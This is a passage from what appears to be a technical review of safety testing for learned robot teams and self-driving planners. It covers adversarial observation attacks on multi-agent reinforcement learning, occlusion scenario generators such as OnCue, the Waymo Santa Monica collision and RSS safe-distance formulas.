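The evidence that people benefit is weaker. The pruning paper states that human-subject studies consistently favour trees over neural policies, citing Freitas (2014) and Lipton (2017), but Freitas's is a position paper and Lipton's writing on the subject presents arguments rather than experiments. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes only that trees are "often considered" the most interpretable type of model. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues as evidence that people understand and trust learned agents less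 than simpler ones, even when the learned agents perform better. But trust makes a team safer only if people trust its agents in the right situations.

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. A supervisor might do better with one line about why A stopped than with A's whole tree. That is a guess, because neither Chen and colleagues nor Remy and colleagues asked an operator to find a fault. Chen's group judged their trees by performance and computing time, and Remy's group compared their numbers with their own intuition.

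Another objection is that published rules help attackers, and some do. An attacker who knows how much disagreement a perception defence tolerates can keep each false shift just below that limit. A hostile B that knows A yields in most encounters can keep driving. Anyone who knows that A treats every stranger as a possible attacker can block a narrow aisle by standing in it.

But secrecy offers limited protection. Gleave and colleagues' attackers needed no access to their victims' networks, and anyone can discover the aisle trick by watching A for an afternoon. A worst-case filter loses no safety when its rules become public, because it already accounts for the most harmful action within the assumed limits. The attacker in the aisle can delay A but can't make it collide. A warehouse can therefore publish its speed assumptions and safety distances, which regulators need, and keep its detection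 thresholds confidential. If a team randomises its plans to be unpredictable, it can publish the probabilities too, as long as nobody outside the team learns its choices in advance.

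## Testing learned teams under noise and attack

Engineers can test how a learned team copes with false readings by deliberately disturbing it in a simulator. The result depends partly on how the simulator defines "unsafe", and that definition varies even between tests with the same name.

### What the safety costs count

Gu and colleagues introduced Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo together with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, because no public test suite for safe multi-agent learning existed at the time. It builds on the physics simulator MuJoCo, and its agents jointly control one robot or a linked pair. In one task, they move a running robot called HalfCheetah down a corridor with moving obstacles. Each step within 9 metres of an obstacle adds 1 to the safety cost. Closeness to a wall adds to the cost in the ant tasks but not in this one.

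A second suite, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, comes from the same group, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one of the suite's tasks, two simulated hands turn two objects, and different agents control different parts of the hands. The cost is 1 for each step in which a particular finger moves outside its permitted range.

The driving simulator highway-env is closest to the warehouse. Zhu and colleagues used its junction without traffic lights, where each vehicle is a separate agent. Their cost at each step is

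c = k Σ max(0, τ − TTCᵢⱼ),

where the sum runs over pairs of vehicles that are close together, TTCᵢⱼ is the time until vehicles i and j would collide at their present velocities, τ is a threshold and k a scaling factor. With τ = 3 seconds and k = 1, two vehicles that are 1 second from a collision cost 2 per step, and two that are 2.5 seconds away cost 0.5. This cost reflects how close a near miss was, whereas the other two suites only count unsafe steps.

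Researchers also use the name Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo for tasks with a different cost. *DeepSafeMPC* (2024) describes its cost as a penalty for unsafe states such as excessive speed, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) has similar speed-limited tasks for teams. The choice of cost affects the conclusions. When two agents controlled a speed-limited ant, MAPPO-Lagrangian had zero cost and a reward of 2,423, while unconstrained MAPPO had a cost of 894 and a reward of 4,260. In Gu and colleagues' ant tasks with walls, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a higher reward than MAPPO. A speed limit directly restricts a robot rewarded for running fast, whereas the robot only has to avoid walls.

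Most of these suites were not designed to test safety and robustness together. *OmniPiano* (2026), a newer suite in which robot hands play the piano, covers both, as well as multi-agent learning.

### Robustness and resilience

Suppose that dust makes robot C's lidar unreliable for ten minutes. The team may keep working through the disturbance, or it may fail but recover once the lidar is clean. Li and colleagues, whose 82,620 experiments compared many kinds of disturbance, define these abilities separately:

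robustness = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], with the disturbance u acting throughout,

resilience = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], starting from a state that u has caused, but without u.

Both averages also cover the possible disturbances. In the warehouse, resilience is the team's expected reward from the moment the dust is gone, starting wherever the robots ended up, perhaps jammed together at the crossing. A team can have one ability without the other. Some policies recover from unusual positions but fail when small errors keep misleading them, while others tolerate constant noise but can't recover from positions that were rare in training.

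Li and colleagues trained teams with the MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG algorithms. They varied 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) one at a time, which gave 34 versions. With 18 tasks and five random seeds, this made 3,060 trained teams. They then put each team through 27 tests: one undisturbed, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience.

Six of the 13 disturbances altered observations, six altered actions and one changed physical properties such as a robot's mass. The observation and action disturbances ranged from random behaviour or noise to attacks optimised by learning, and each affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly.

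Under mild disturbances, the teams that did best undisturbed also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to other kinds, and robustness to small errors in every agent did not carry over to a large error in one. MAPPO and HAPPO did better under altered observations, while MADDPG did better under altered actions, probably because it adds noise to its own actions throughout training.

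Hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of algorithm in half of the tasks. When Li and colleagues picked the best settings for each task, reward without disturbances rose by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. Letting the critic learn faster than the actor usually helped, as did keeping the version of the team that had done best on all three measures instead of the final version. Giving all agents the same network, a common practice, often made results worse, possibly because the agents then have the same weaknesses, but it helped when the agents were identical.

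With the average gains, a tuned team earns more both with and without a disturbance, but it loses a larger share of its reward when disturbed. For example, a team that earned 100 undisturbed and 60 under a disturbance would earn 153 and 81 after tuning, so it would keep 53% of its normal reward instead of 60%. Li and colleagues also chose the settings by performance under the same disturbances they used to measure the gains, so the improvement might be smaller under a new kind of disturbance. However, the same settings raised robustness by 66% for teams trained with ERNIE, a method designed for robustness, so the benefit isn't limited to ordinary training.

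All these figures measure reward, which is the bigger problem for a warehouse. A disturbed team could score well on both robustness and resilience if it kept delivering bins, even while passing too close to workers.

### When reward hides the danger

Zhu and colleagues attacked trained teams from four safe algorithms and recorded reward and safety cost separately. The algorithms were MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, HASAC-Lag (which also penalizes expected cost) and WCMASAC (which limits the average cost of the worst outcomes). In the main test, six agents turned objects with two simulated hands, and the attack falsified the observations of one, two or three randomly chosen agents, changing each number in an observation by at most 0.06.

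The MinMax attack looks for the most harmful combination of actions by the compromised agents, assuming the other agents will try to compensate. It then alters those agents' observations so that their policies choose actions close to the harmful ones. The table compares the cost-seeking version of MinMax with random noise of the same maximum size, each applied to three agents.

| Training method | Reward: normal | Reward: noise | Reward: attack | Cost: normal | Cost: noise | Cost: attack |
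|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 618.7 | 597.4 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 609.7 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 501.9 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| MACPO | 526.3 | 497.4 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

The MAPPO-Lagrangian team's cost rose from 0 to 21.4, or about 21 unsafe steps per run if each adds 1 to the cost. Its reward stayed slightly above normal.

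Another version of the attack steered the compromised agents towards actions with a high predicted reward. This also raised the safety cost. For HASAC-Lag, reward rose by 8% and safety cost rose from 26.9 to 50.1. Reward probably rose because the safety limit had been holding it down. Similarly, warehouse robots that stopped slowing down at blind corners would deliver more bins but would be more likely to collide.

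For two of the four teams, MACPO and HASAC-Lag, noise raised the cost about as much as the attack did. MACPO's costs of 128.8 and 129.8 differ by far less than their spreads of ±45.9 and ±41.5. An attacker's detailed knowledge therefore added little to the danger for these two teams, and a faulty sensor might do similar harm. The attack kept the reward up, however, whereas noise lowered it by 5% to 8%. MACPO's team was also a poor example of a safe team, since its cost was already 66.1 before any disturbance.

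Noise hardly affected the safety of the other two teams, but the attack made them less safe. So a team that passes a noise test may still be vulnerable to an attacker.

The attacker in this study had full access to the system's state, the policies and the critics. With two compromised agents, it needed about 0.6 seconds to compute the false observations for a single step. A simulator can pause for that long, but a robot that decides ten times a second would make six decisions in that time. The study therefore shows how much harm small errors can do in a bad case, but it is weaker evidence of what an intruder could do to a working robot.

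### Why the number of compromised agents matters

Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the damage. If the attacker falsifies the observations of m agents for one step, the expected safety cost rises by at most

2m²εLC(p + γ/(1 − γ)).

Here ε is the largest change to an observation, and L limits how strongly an agent's policy responds to such a change. C sets the scale of a single agent's influence on the cost, p is the highest probability that any joint action makes the next state unsafe, and γ is the discount factor.

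The limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, m, because it is the product of two bounds that are each proportional to m. Each compromised agent can shift the team's joint behaviour by at most εL, so m agents can shift it by at most mεL. Each agent's action can also change the expected cost by at most a fixed amount, so m agents can change it by at most m times that amount. Doubling the number of compromised agents therefore quadruples the limit, while doubling the size of the false changes only doubles it. If the attack continues throughout a run, the limit has a further term that grows with m³ε².

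The proof assumes that L and C are finite, but not that each agent's effect on safety is independent of the others'. It gives only an upper bound on the possible harm. The attack raised WCMASAC's cost by 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 with one, two and three compromised agents, roughly in proportion to the number of agents compromised. If the increase had grown with the square of that number, it would have been 54 for three agents.

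The limit can also be too loose to use. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.06, three compromised agents, and L and C both set to 1 for illustration, it is at least 107. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an endless run can't exceed 100, so the limit adds no information. It becomes informative only when L is small, meaning that policies respond little to small changes in their observations. Zhu and colleagues suggest training policies to have a small L, which has already helped single agents, but they did not test this on teams.

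### Attackers with little access

Full access to a team's policies is a strong assumption. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) considers two attackers that can alter the agents' observations but can't see the policies, the rewards or the training environment. One can read the agents' observations, though not their actions, and tries to make the agents perceive the world differently from one another. The other can't read anything and pushes each agent's observations in a different direction.

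They tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents collect food on a grid, six in a simulated warehouse and six StarCraft battles. The warehouse robots fetch shelves and see only a few squares around them. In five of the six warehouse tasks, the two attacks reduced reward almost as much as an attacker who had also recorded the robots' actions and trained a copy of their policies. The first attack worked better when robots could see further, because their overlapping views made it easier to learn how their observations normally fit together. It needed observations from only 1,000 steps, or less than two minutes at ten steps a second.

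The attacker that read nothing did more harm than random noise in the warehouse and food tasks, but hardly more in three of the StarCraft battles. This attack is still a useful addition to a noise test because it takes almost no compute to run.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, gave their attacker somewhat more information. It saw the agents' observations and actions, trained its own copy of their policies, and falsified one agent's observations at a time, switching targets as the situation changed. In six StarCraft and football tasks, the teams normally won at least 94% of games. With an attack at every step, they won none in four of the tasks and 22% and 28% in the two with the most agents. However, the attacker could override agents' actions while learning the attack, which an outsider attacking a warehouse could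 hardly do.

In these tests, random noise in every agent's observations was about as damaging as the attack on one agent, with win rates between 0% and 23%, although the changes were more than twice as large. A detector of unusual actions also detected the noise more easily, scoring 0.82 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 to 0.71 for the attack.

Both studies of attackers with limited access measured task performance, not safety cost. They show that attackers without access to a team's policies can stop the team from doing its job. It remains open whether such attackers can also make a team unsafe while its reward stays normal, as Zhu and colleagues' attacker did.

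### What to vary and what to report

A test for a working warehouse should report safety cost separately from reward, and calculate that cost from the simulator's true state. If it uses the robots' own readings, a false reading that hides a worker also hides the violation. The test should also measure delay separately, because a team that eventually finishes may still earn much of its reward. Andam and colleagues found that their first attack made some food-collecting runs up to 286% longer.

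Testers should also adapt the attack to each defence. Chen and colleagues' attacker learned afresh against teams trained with ROMANCE, which trains a team against varied attackers. These teams had won 84% to 98% of their games, but under attack they again won none in four tasks and fewer than 30% in the other two. Zhu and colleagues suggest a different defence, an alarm that compares the predicted safety cost with the observed cost. Testing such an alarm requires an attacker that tries to stay just below its threshold.

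The damage also depends on which agents the attacker compromises. Zhu and colleagues chose them at random to avoid exaggerating the effect, but an average over random choices can hide one very vulnerable agent. Andam and colleagues tested choosing victims by how well the other agents' observations predicted the victims' own. This lowered reward by a further 6% to 12% of its normal level on average, and by 58% in the worst case.

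Engineers can test every group of three agents in a team of six, because there are only 20, but a team of 1,000 has more than 10¹³⁹ possible groups of 100. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove that finding the most harmful group is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their search adds one agent at a time, using an estimate of how much worse the team would do. It found more harmful groups than the alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks, but in practice it isn't guaranteed to find the most harmful one.

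Finally, a report should give the spread of results and the number of runs. If costs have a standard deviation of 45 across runs, and each condition has ten runs, two averages must differ by about 40 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. MACPO's increase from 66.1 to 129.8 is larger than that, but the difference between noise and attack is not. Zhu and colleagues give confidence intervals for comparisons with the two most similar earlier attacks, but not for the comparison with noise, which matters most for MACPO.

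The right way to summarize results also depends on the question. Andam and colleagues report the average of the middle half of their runs, which keeps a few unusual games from distorting a comparison of rewards. This average would be a dangerous measure of safety, because with 50 runs it would be the same whether the worst 12 ended in a minor delay or in a collision with a worker.

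## Testing with hidden road users, in simulation and on the road

Recorded traffic is a poor test of how a vehicle handles agents it cannot see, because it contains so few useful cases. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, replayed 33,648 driving logs from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to look for hidden vehicles that emerged into the path of a simulated car, and found three. A planner that crashed in half of all such encounters would still have a one-in-eight chance of avoiding a crash in all three.

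The logs also come from the recording car's own sensors, so they omit any road user who stayed hidden the whole time, such as a pedestrian behind a truck. When a hidden road user does emerge, a replay always shows it at the recorded moment, so testers can't find out what would have happened if it had emerged half a second later. Researchers therefore add their own hidden road users to recorded scenes.

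### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

Earlier search methods mostly disturbed what was already in the scene. Koren and colleagues applied one such method, adaptive stress testing, to self-driving cars in 2018. An algorithm chooses the random disturbances in a simulation, such as pedestrians' movements and sensor noise. It is rewarded for causing a collision and penalized for unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable failure.

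Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, look instead for a vehicle the car may never have observed. Their program takes a road map, the car's state and the recent tracks of all visible road users. It fills the hidden areas with possible vehicles and pedestrians, then traces each one backwards in time to check that it could have stayed hidden.

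Suppose a parked van has hidden a 6-metre stretch of a side street for the past second, while the road behind that stretch was visible and empty. A vehicle now in the middle of the stretch and moving at 8 metres per second would have been visible a second ago, so the program rules it out. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second would have been hidden then too, so it remains possible. Checking 20 past frames instead of one removed 18% of the possible starting positions on average, and between 5% and 35% in individual scenes.

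The program then searches for

min max J(car's path, hidden vehicle's path),

where J scores the car's progress and comfort and is minus infinity if the two collide. The car chooses its path for the maximum, and the hidden vehicle chooses for the minimum. In each round, the program tries a library of legal movements that would hit the car on its current plan, finds the car's best answer to each, and keeps the movement that leaves the car with the lowest score. The car's answer becomes its new plan, and the search continues until the score stops falling.

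In six of eight recorded scenes, the search found a legal path that led to a collision with the car's plan, but the car could still avoid the collision in all six. The car scored between 84.7 and 96.3 in those scenes, compared with 100 for an undisturbed drive. A test that counted collisions with the original plan would have reported six dangerous scenes without showing that the car could avoid the collisions. In the other two scenes, the search found no such path, which doesn't prove that none exists.

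These results don't give a failure rate for any existing planner, because the search program also chooses the car's responses. It chooses them using the hidden vehicle's whole path, so a collision may be avoidable only for a driver who knows that path in advance.

### Controlling when the hidden agent appears

OnCue controls how much warning the car gets. A tester chooses a recorded scene, a type of road user, a point of conflict and a reaction window W, the time between the hidden agent's first appearance and the collision. A reference car follows the recorded route and ignores the added agent. If it reaches the point of conflict at time t_c, the agent must come into view at

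t_e = t_c − W.

With t_c = 6 seconds and W = 2 seconds, the agent has to appear at 4 seconds. Its appearance and arrival times both matter, because if they were each half a second late, the window would still be 2 seconds but the surrounding traffic would have moved.

The program works backwards from the point of conflict to find where the agent must first become visible and where it could have started out of sight. A neural network trained on recorded traffic then proposes 64 ways of moving through those points. The program accepts a proposal only if the agent stays hidden until it is due to appear, stays within its motion limits and gives a reaction window within 0.2 seconds of the requested one. In 90% to 97% of accepted cases, depending on the type of road user, the agent also appeared and reached the point of conflict within 0.2 seconds of the requested times.

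Ma and colleagues generated 13,572 valid vehicle tests from logs that had supplied only three. Over all vehicle requests with a possible hidden start, OnCue matched the requested window in 40% of cases, and the best alternative matched it in 27%. In a comparison limited to requests that OnCue had already met, it matched the window in 93% of cases, and none of the five other generators exceeded 42%.

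The generated scenes are not fully realistic, because recorded traffic can't brake for an added vehicle. In the comparison, 46% of OnCue's added vehicles overlapped another road user at some point. Of the 644 planner tests, 124 had this fault, but leaving them out did not change the main trends for pedestrians and cyclists.

### Which planners fail, and why

To determine whether the planner could have avoided a collision, OnCue's program tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and swerving for each case. A case is "reactive" if at least one combination is safe when started as the hazard comes into view. It is "anticipatory" if the car can escape only by acting earlier, at the moment when it would have seen the hazard if nothing had blocked its view.

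When PDM-Closed, a planner that compares several candidate paths, could see through obstacles, 56 of its collisions disappeared. In 35 of those collisions, the car still had a safe manoeuvre after the hazard appeared, so engineers can't attribute them to the blocked view alone.

The table shows collision rates in the anticipatory cases. Three of the planners use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The last column gives the median distance covered in four seconds in the pedestrian scenes when there is no hazard.

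| Planner | Pedestrians (61 tests) | Cyclists (53 tests) | Vehicles (31 tests) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, reacts to visible traffic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40.9 m |
| IDM, drives slowly | 11.6% | 21.2% | 11.1% | 23.9 m |
| IDM, imagines hidden hazards | 23.7% | 32.6% | 16.0% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 87.9% | 69.4% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver, a learned planner | 73.9% | 79.2% | 90.3% | 45.6 m |

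The 100% in the first row follows almost directly from the definition, since this planner reacts only once the hazard is visible, and the program found no escape from that point. The third row is more surprising because, in the pedestrian scenes, the planner that planned around hypothetical hidden hazards made less progress than the one that drove slowly, and it collided twice as often.

The slow planner's low collision rate is also partly misleading. It succeeded in only 6.1% of the pedestrian tests. A run counts as a success only if the car meets the hazard roughly on schedule and breaks no road or vehicle limits. A slow car can avoid a collision without dealing with the hazard, either because it arrives after a cyclist has passed or because it never gets close enough to make a waiting pedestrian step out.

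More warning doesn't help every planner. When Ma and colleagues lengthened the warning window from one second to three, PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, but LatentDriver's rose. In 29 situations, LatentDriver avoided the cyclist with one second's warning but hit them with three seconds' warning. In the short-window tests it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. In the long-window tests it typically didn't brake. The cyclist also moves more slowly when the window is longer, so the tests differ in more than warning time.

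After training on OnCue's safe manoeuvres, LatentDriver collided in 23.7% of 484 reactive tests, compared with 78.4% after extra training on ordinary logs alone. The OnCue-trained version covered 12.7 metres less in eight seconds when there was no hazard, and its rate of contact with other road users rose from 0.4% to 4.6%. Slower driving explains only part of the gain, because in tests where this version drove at least as far as the other, its collision rate was still 35 percentage points lower.

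### What each measure hides

Any single measure can make a poor planner look good.

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | How hard the impacts were, and whether the vehicle met the hazard at all |
| Impact speed | How often collisions happen |
| Time to collision | Anyone still out of sight, or standing behind a van and about to step out |
| Needless braking | That slowing for a blind corner can be right even when nobody is there |
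| Progress | Distance gained by rushing past blind spots |
| Controller infeasibility (no permitted action found) | Whether anyone was in danger at the time |

Average impact speed can rise when a planner improves. If a planner has nine collisions at 2 metres per second and one at 10, the average is 2.8 metres per second. A planner that prevents the nine mild collisions but not the severe one has an average of 10.

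OcclusionCBF's 70% success rate counts infeasibility as a failure, while Chung and colleagues' 100% safety rate leaves it out, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

### What a clean record proves

If a vehicle collides with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of n trials without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest collision rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

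p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

For 100 trials, p is 2.95%, so a vehicle that collides in almost 3% of encounters would still complete all 100 without a collision one time in twenty. One collision in 100 trials raises the upper limit on the collision rate to about 4.7%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a collision. Tan and colleagues' eight scenes are far too few to support such a conclusion. Even if they were a fair sample, up to 31% of similar scenes could contain an attacker for which the search finds no safe answer.

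Repeating a scene adds little evidence. If a deterministic planner runs each of ten scenes ten times, the tester has ten independent results, not 100, and the limit is 26%. Similarly, OnCue's 644 tests came from 370 drives, so Ma and colleagues treated each drive as one unit when they calculated confidence intervals.

The limit also applies only to encounters like those in the test. PDM-Closed's 83.8% is its collision rate per anticipatory encounter with a pedestrian. A car that had one such encounter every 100,000 kilometres would have about 0.84 collisions over that distance. If it had one every million kilometres, it would have a tenth as many collisions per kilometre. Testers can use these rates to compare planners, but to predict crashes they would also need to know how often such encounters happen.

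### Collisions on the road

Driverless cars have hit road users who came out from behind other vehicles. Nyberg and colleagues list three reported collisions involving cars operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company. In San Francisco, a city bus hid another car in October 2023, and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. In Phoenix, an SUV in the next lane hid a left-turning vehicle in April 2024. The injuries were minor, and the reports do not assign blame.

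In the best-documented case, a Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was approaching at 17 miles per hour. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

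The figure for the speed at impact comes from Waymo, because the NTSB's account doesn't give one. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts it at under 6 miles per hour and reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. Waymo's mandatory crash report to the regulator, reproduced in *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also gives 6. Waymo adds that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. If both figures are right, the actual impact had less than a fifth of the energy of the modeled one.

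That comparison is about how quickly a driver reacts, and it appears to start with both drivers at the same speed. It doesn't cover whether a careful driver would have driven more slowly past a line of stopped cars outside a school. At a constant braking rate, stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes the same distance as stopping completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 miles per hour. If Waymo's figures are right, this rough calculation implies that a car braking equally hard from the same place at 15 miles per hour would have stopped before the point of impact. This doesn't show that the Waymo car was at fault, since it was well below the speed limit.

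The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 28 January. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also covers the car's intended behaviour near schools, its adherence to speed limits and its response after the impact. The document describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, which reviewed video from the school and the car, describes it as part of the queue.

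Neither agency's account includes a conclusion about the cause. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal dated 9 November 2026, mentions the January investigation but gives no outcome.

The same report describes a second problem involving children near large vehicles. Drivers must by law stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, which protects children the bus may hide. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes drove past such buses, and said it had fully deployed the correction by mid-November. NHTSA has opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after that correction. In one incident in Austin, Texas, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

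### What a car may assume about people it cannot see

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, turns careful driving into formulas with stated assumptions. For a car that follows another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the following car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate during that time and b the least it will then brake. The car in front travels at v_f and brakes at no more than b_f. If both drive at 10 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and b_f = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 14.1 metres. When the gap is too small, the car must make a "proper response", which here means braking at b or harder after the response time. Nyberg and colleagues note that a safety filter can use such distances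 as its check and the proper response as its fallback.

RSS also requires caution where visibility is limited. It defines an object's exposure time as the moment the car first sees it, and Ma and colleagues adopted this definition for OnCue. Before that moment, the car's obligations depend on what it may reasonably assume about people out of sight.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists properties of other road users, such as speed, acceleration and response time, for which developers must consider reasonably foreseeable limits. It doesn't set numerical values for those limits.

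Those values can determine how fast a car drives past a school. Suppose a child could step out 1.5 metres to the side of a car's path, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, starting 0.2 seconds after the child appears. If the developer assumes that children walk at 1.5 metres per second, the child needs one second to reach the car's path, which leaves 0.8 seconds for braking. The car can stop in that time from 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 metres per second, or 12.5 miles per hour. If the developer assumes that children run at 3 metres per second, only 0.3 seconds are left for braking, and the car must drive at no more than 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 metres per second, or 4.7 miles per hour.
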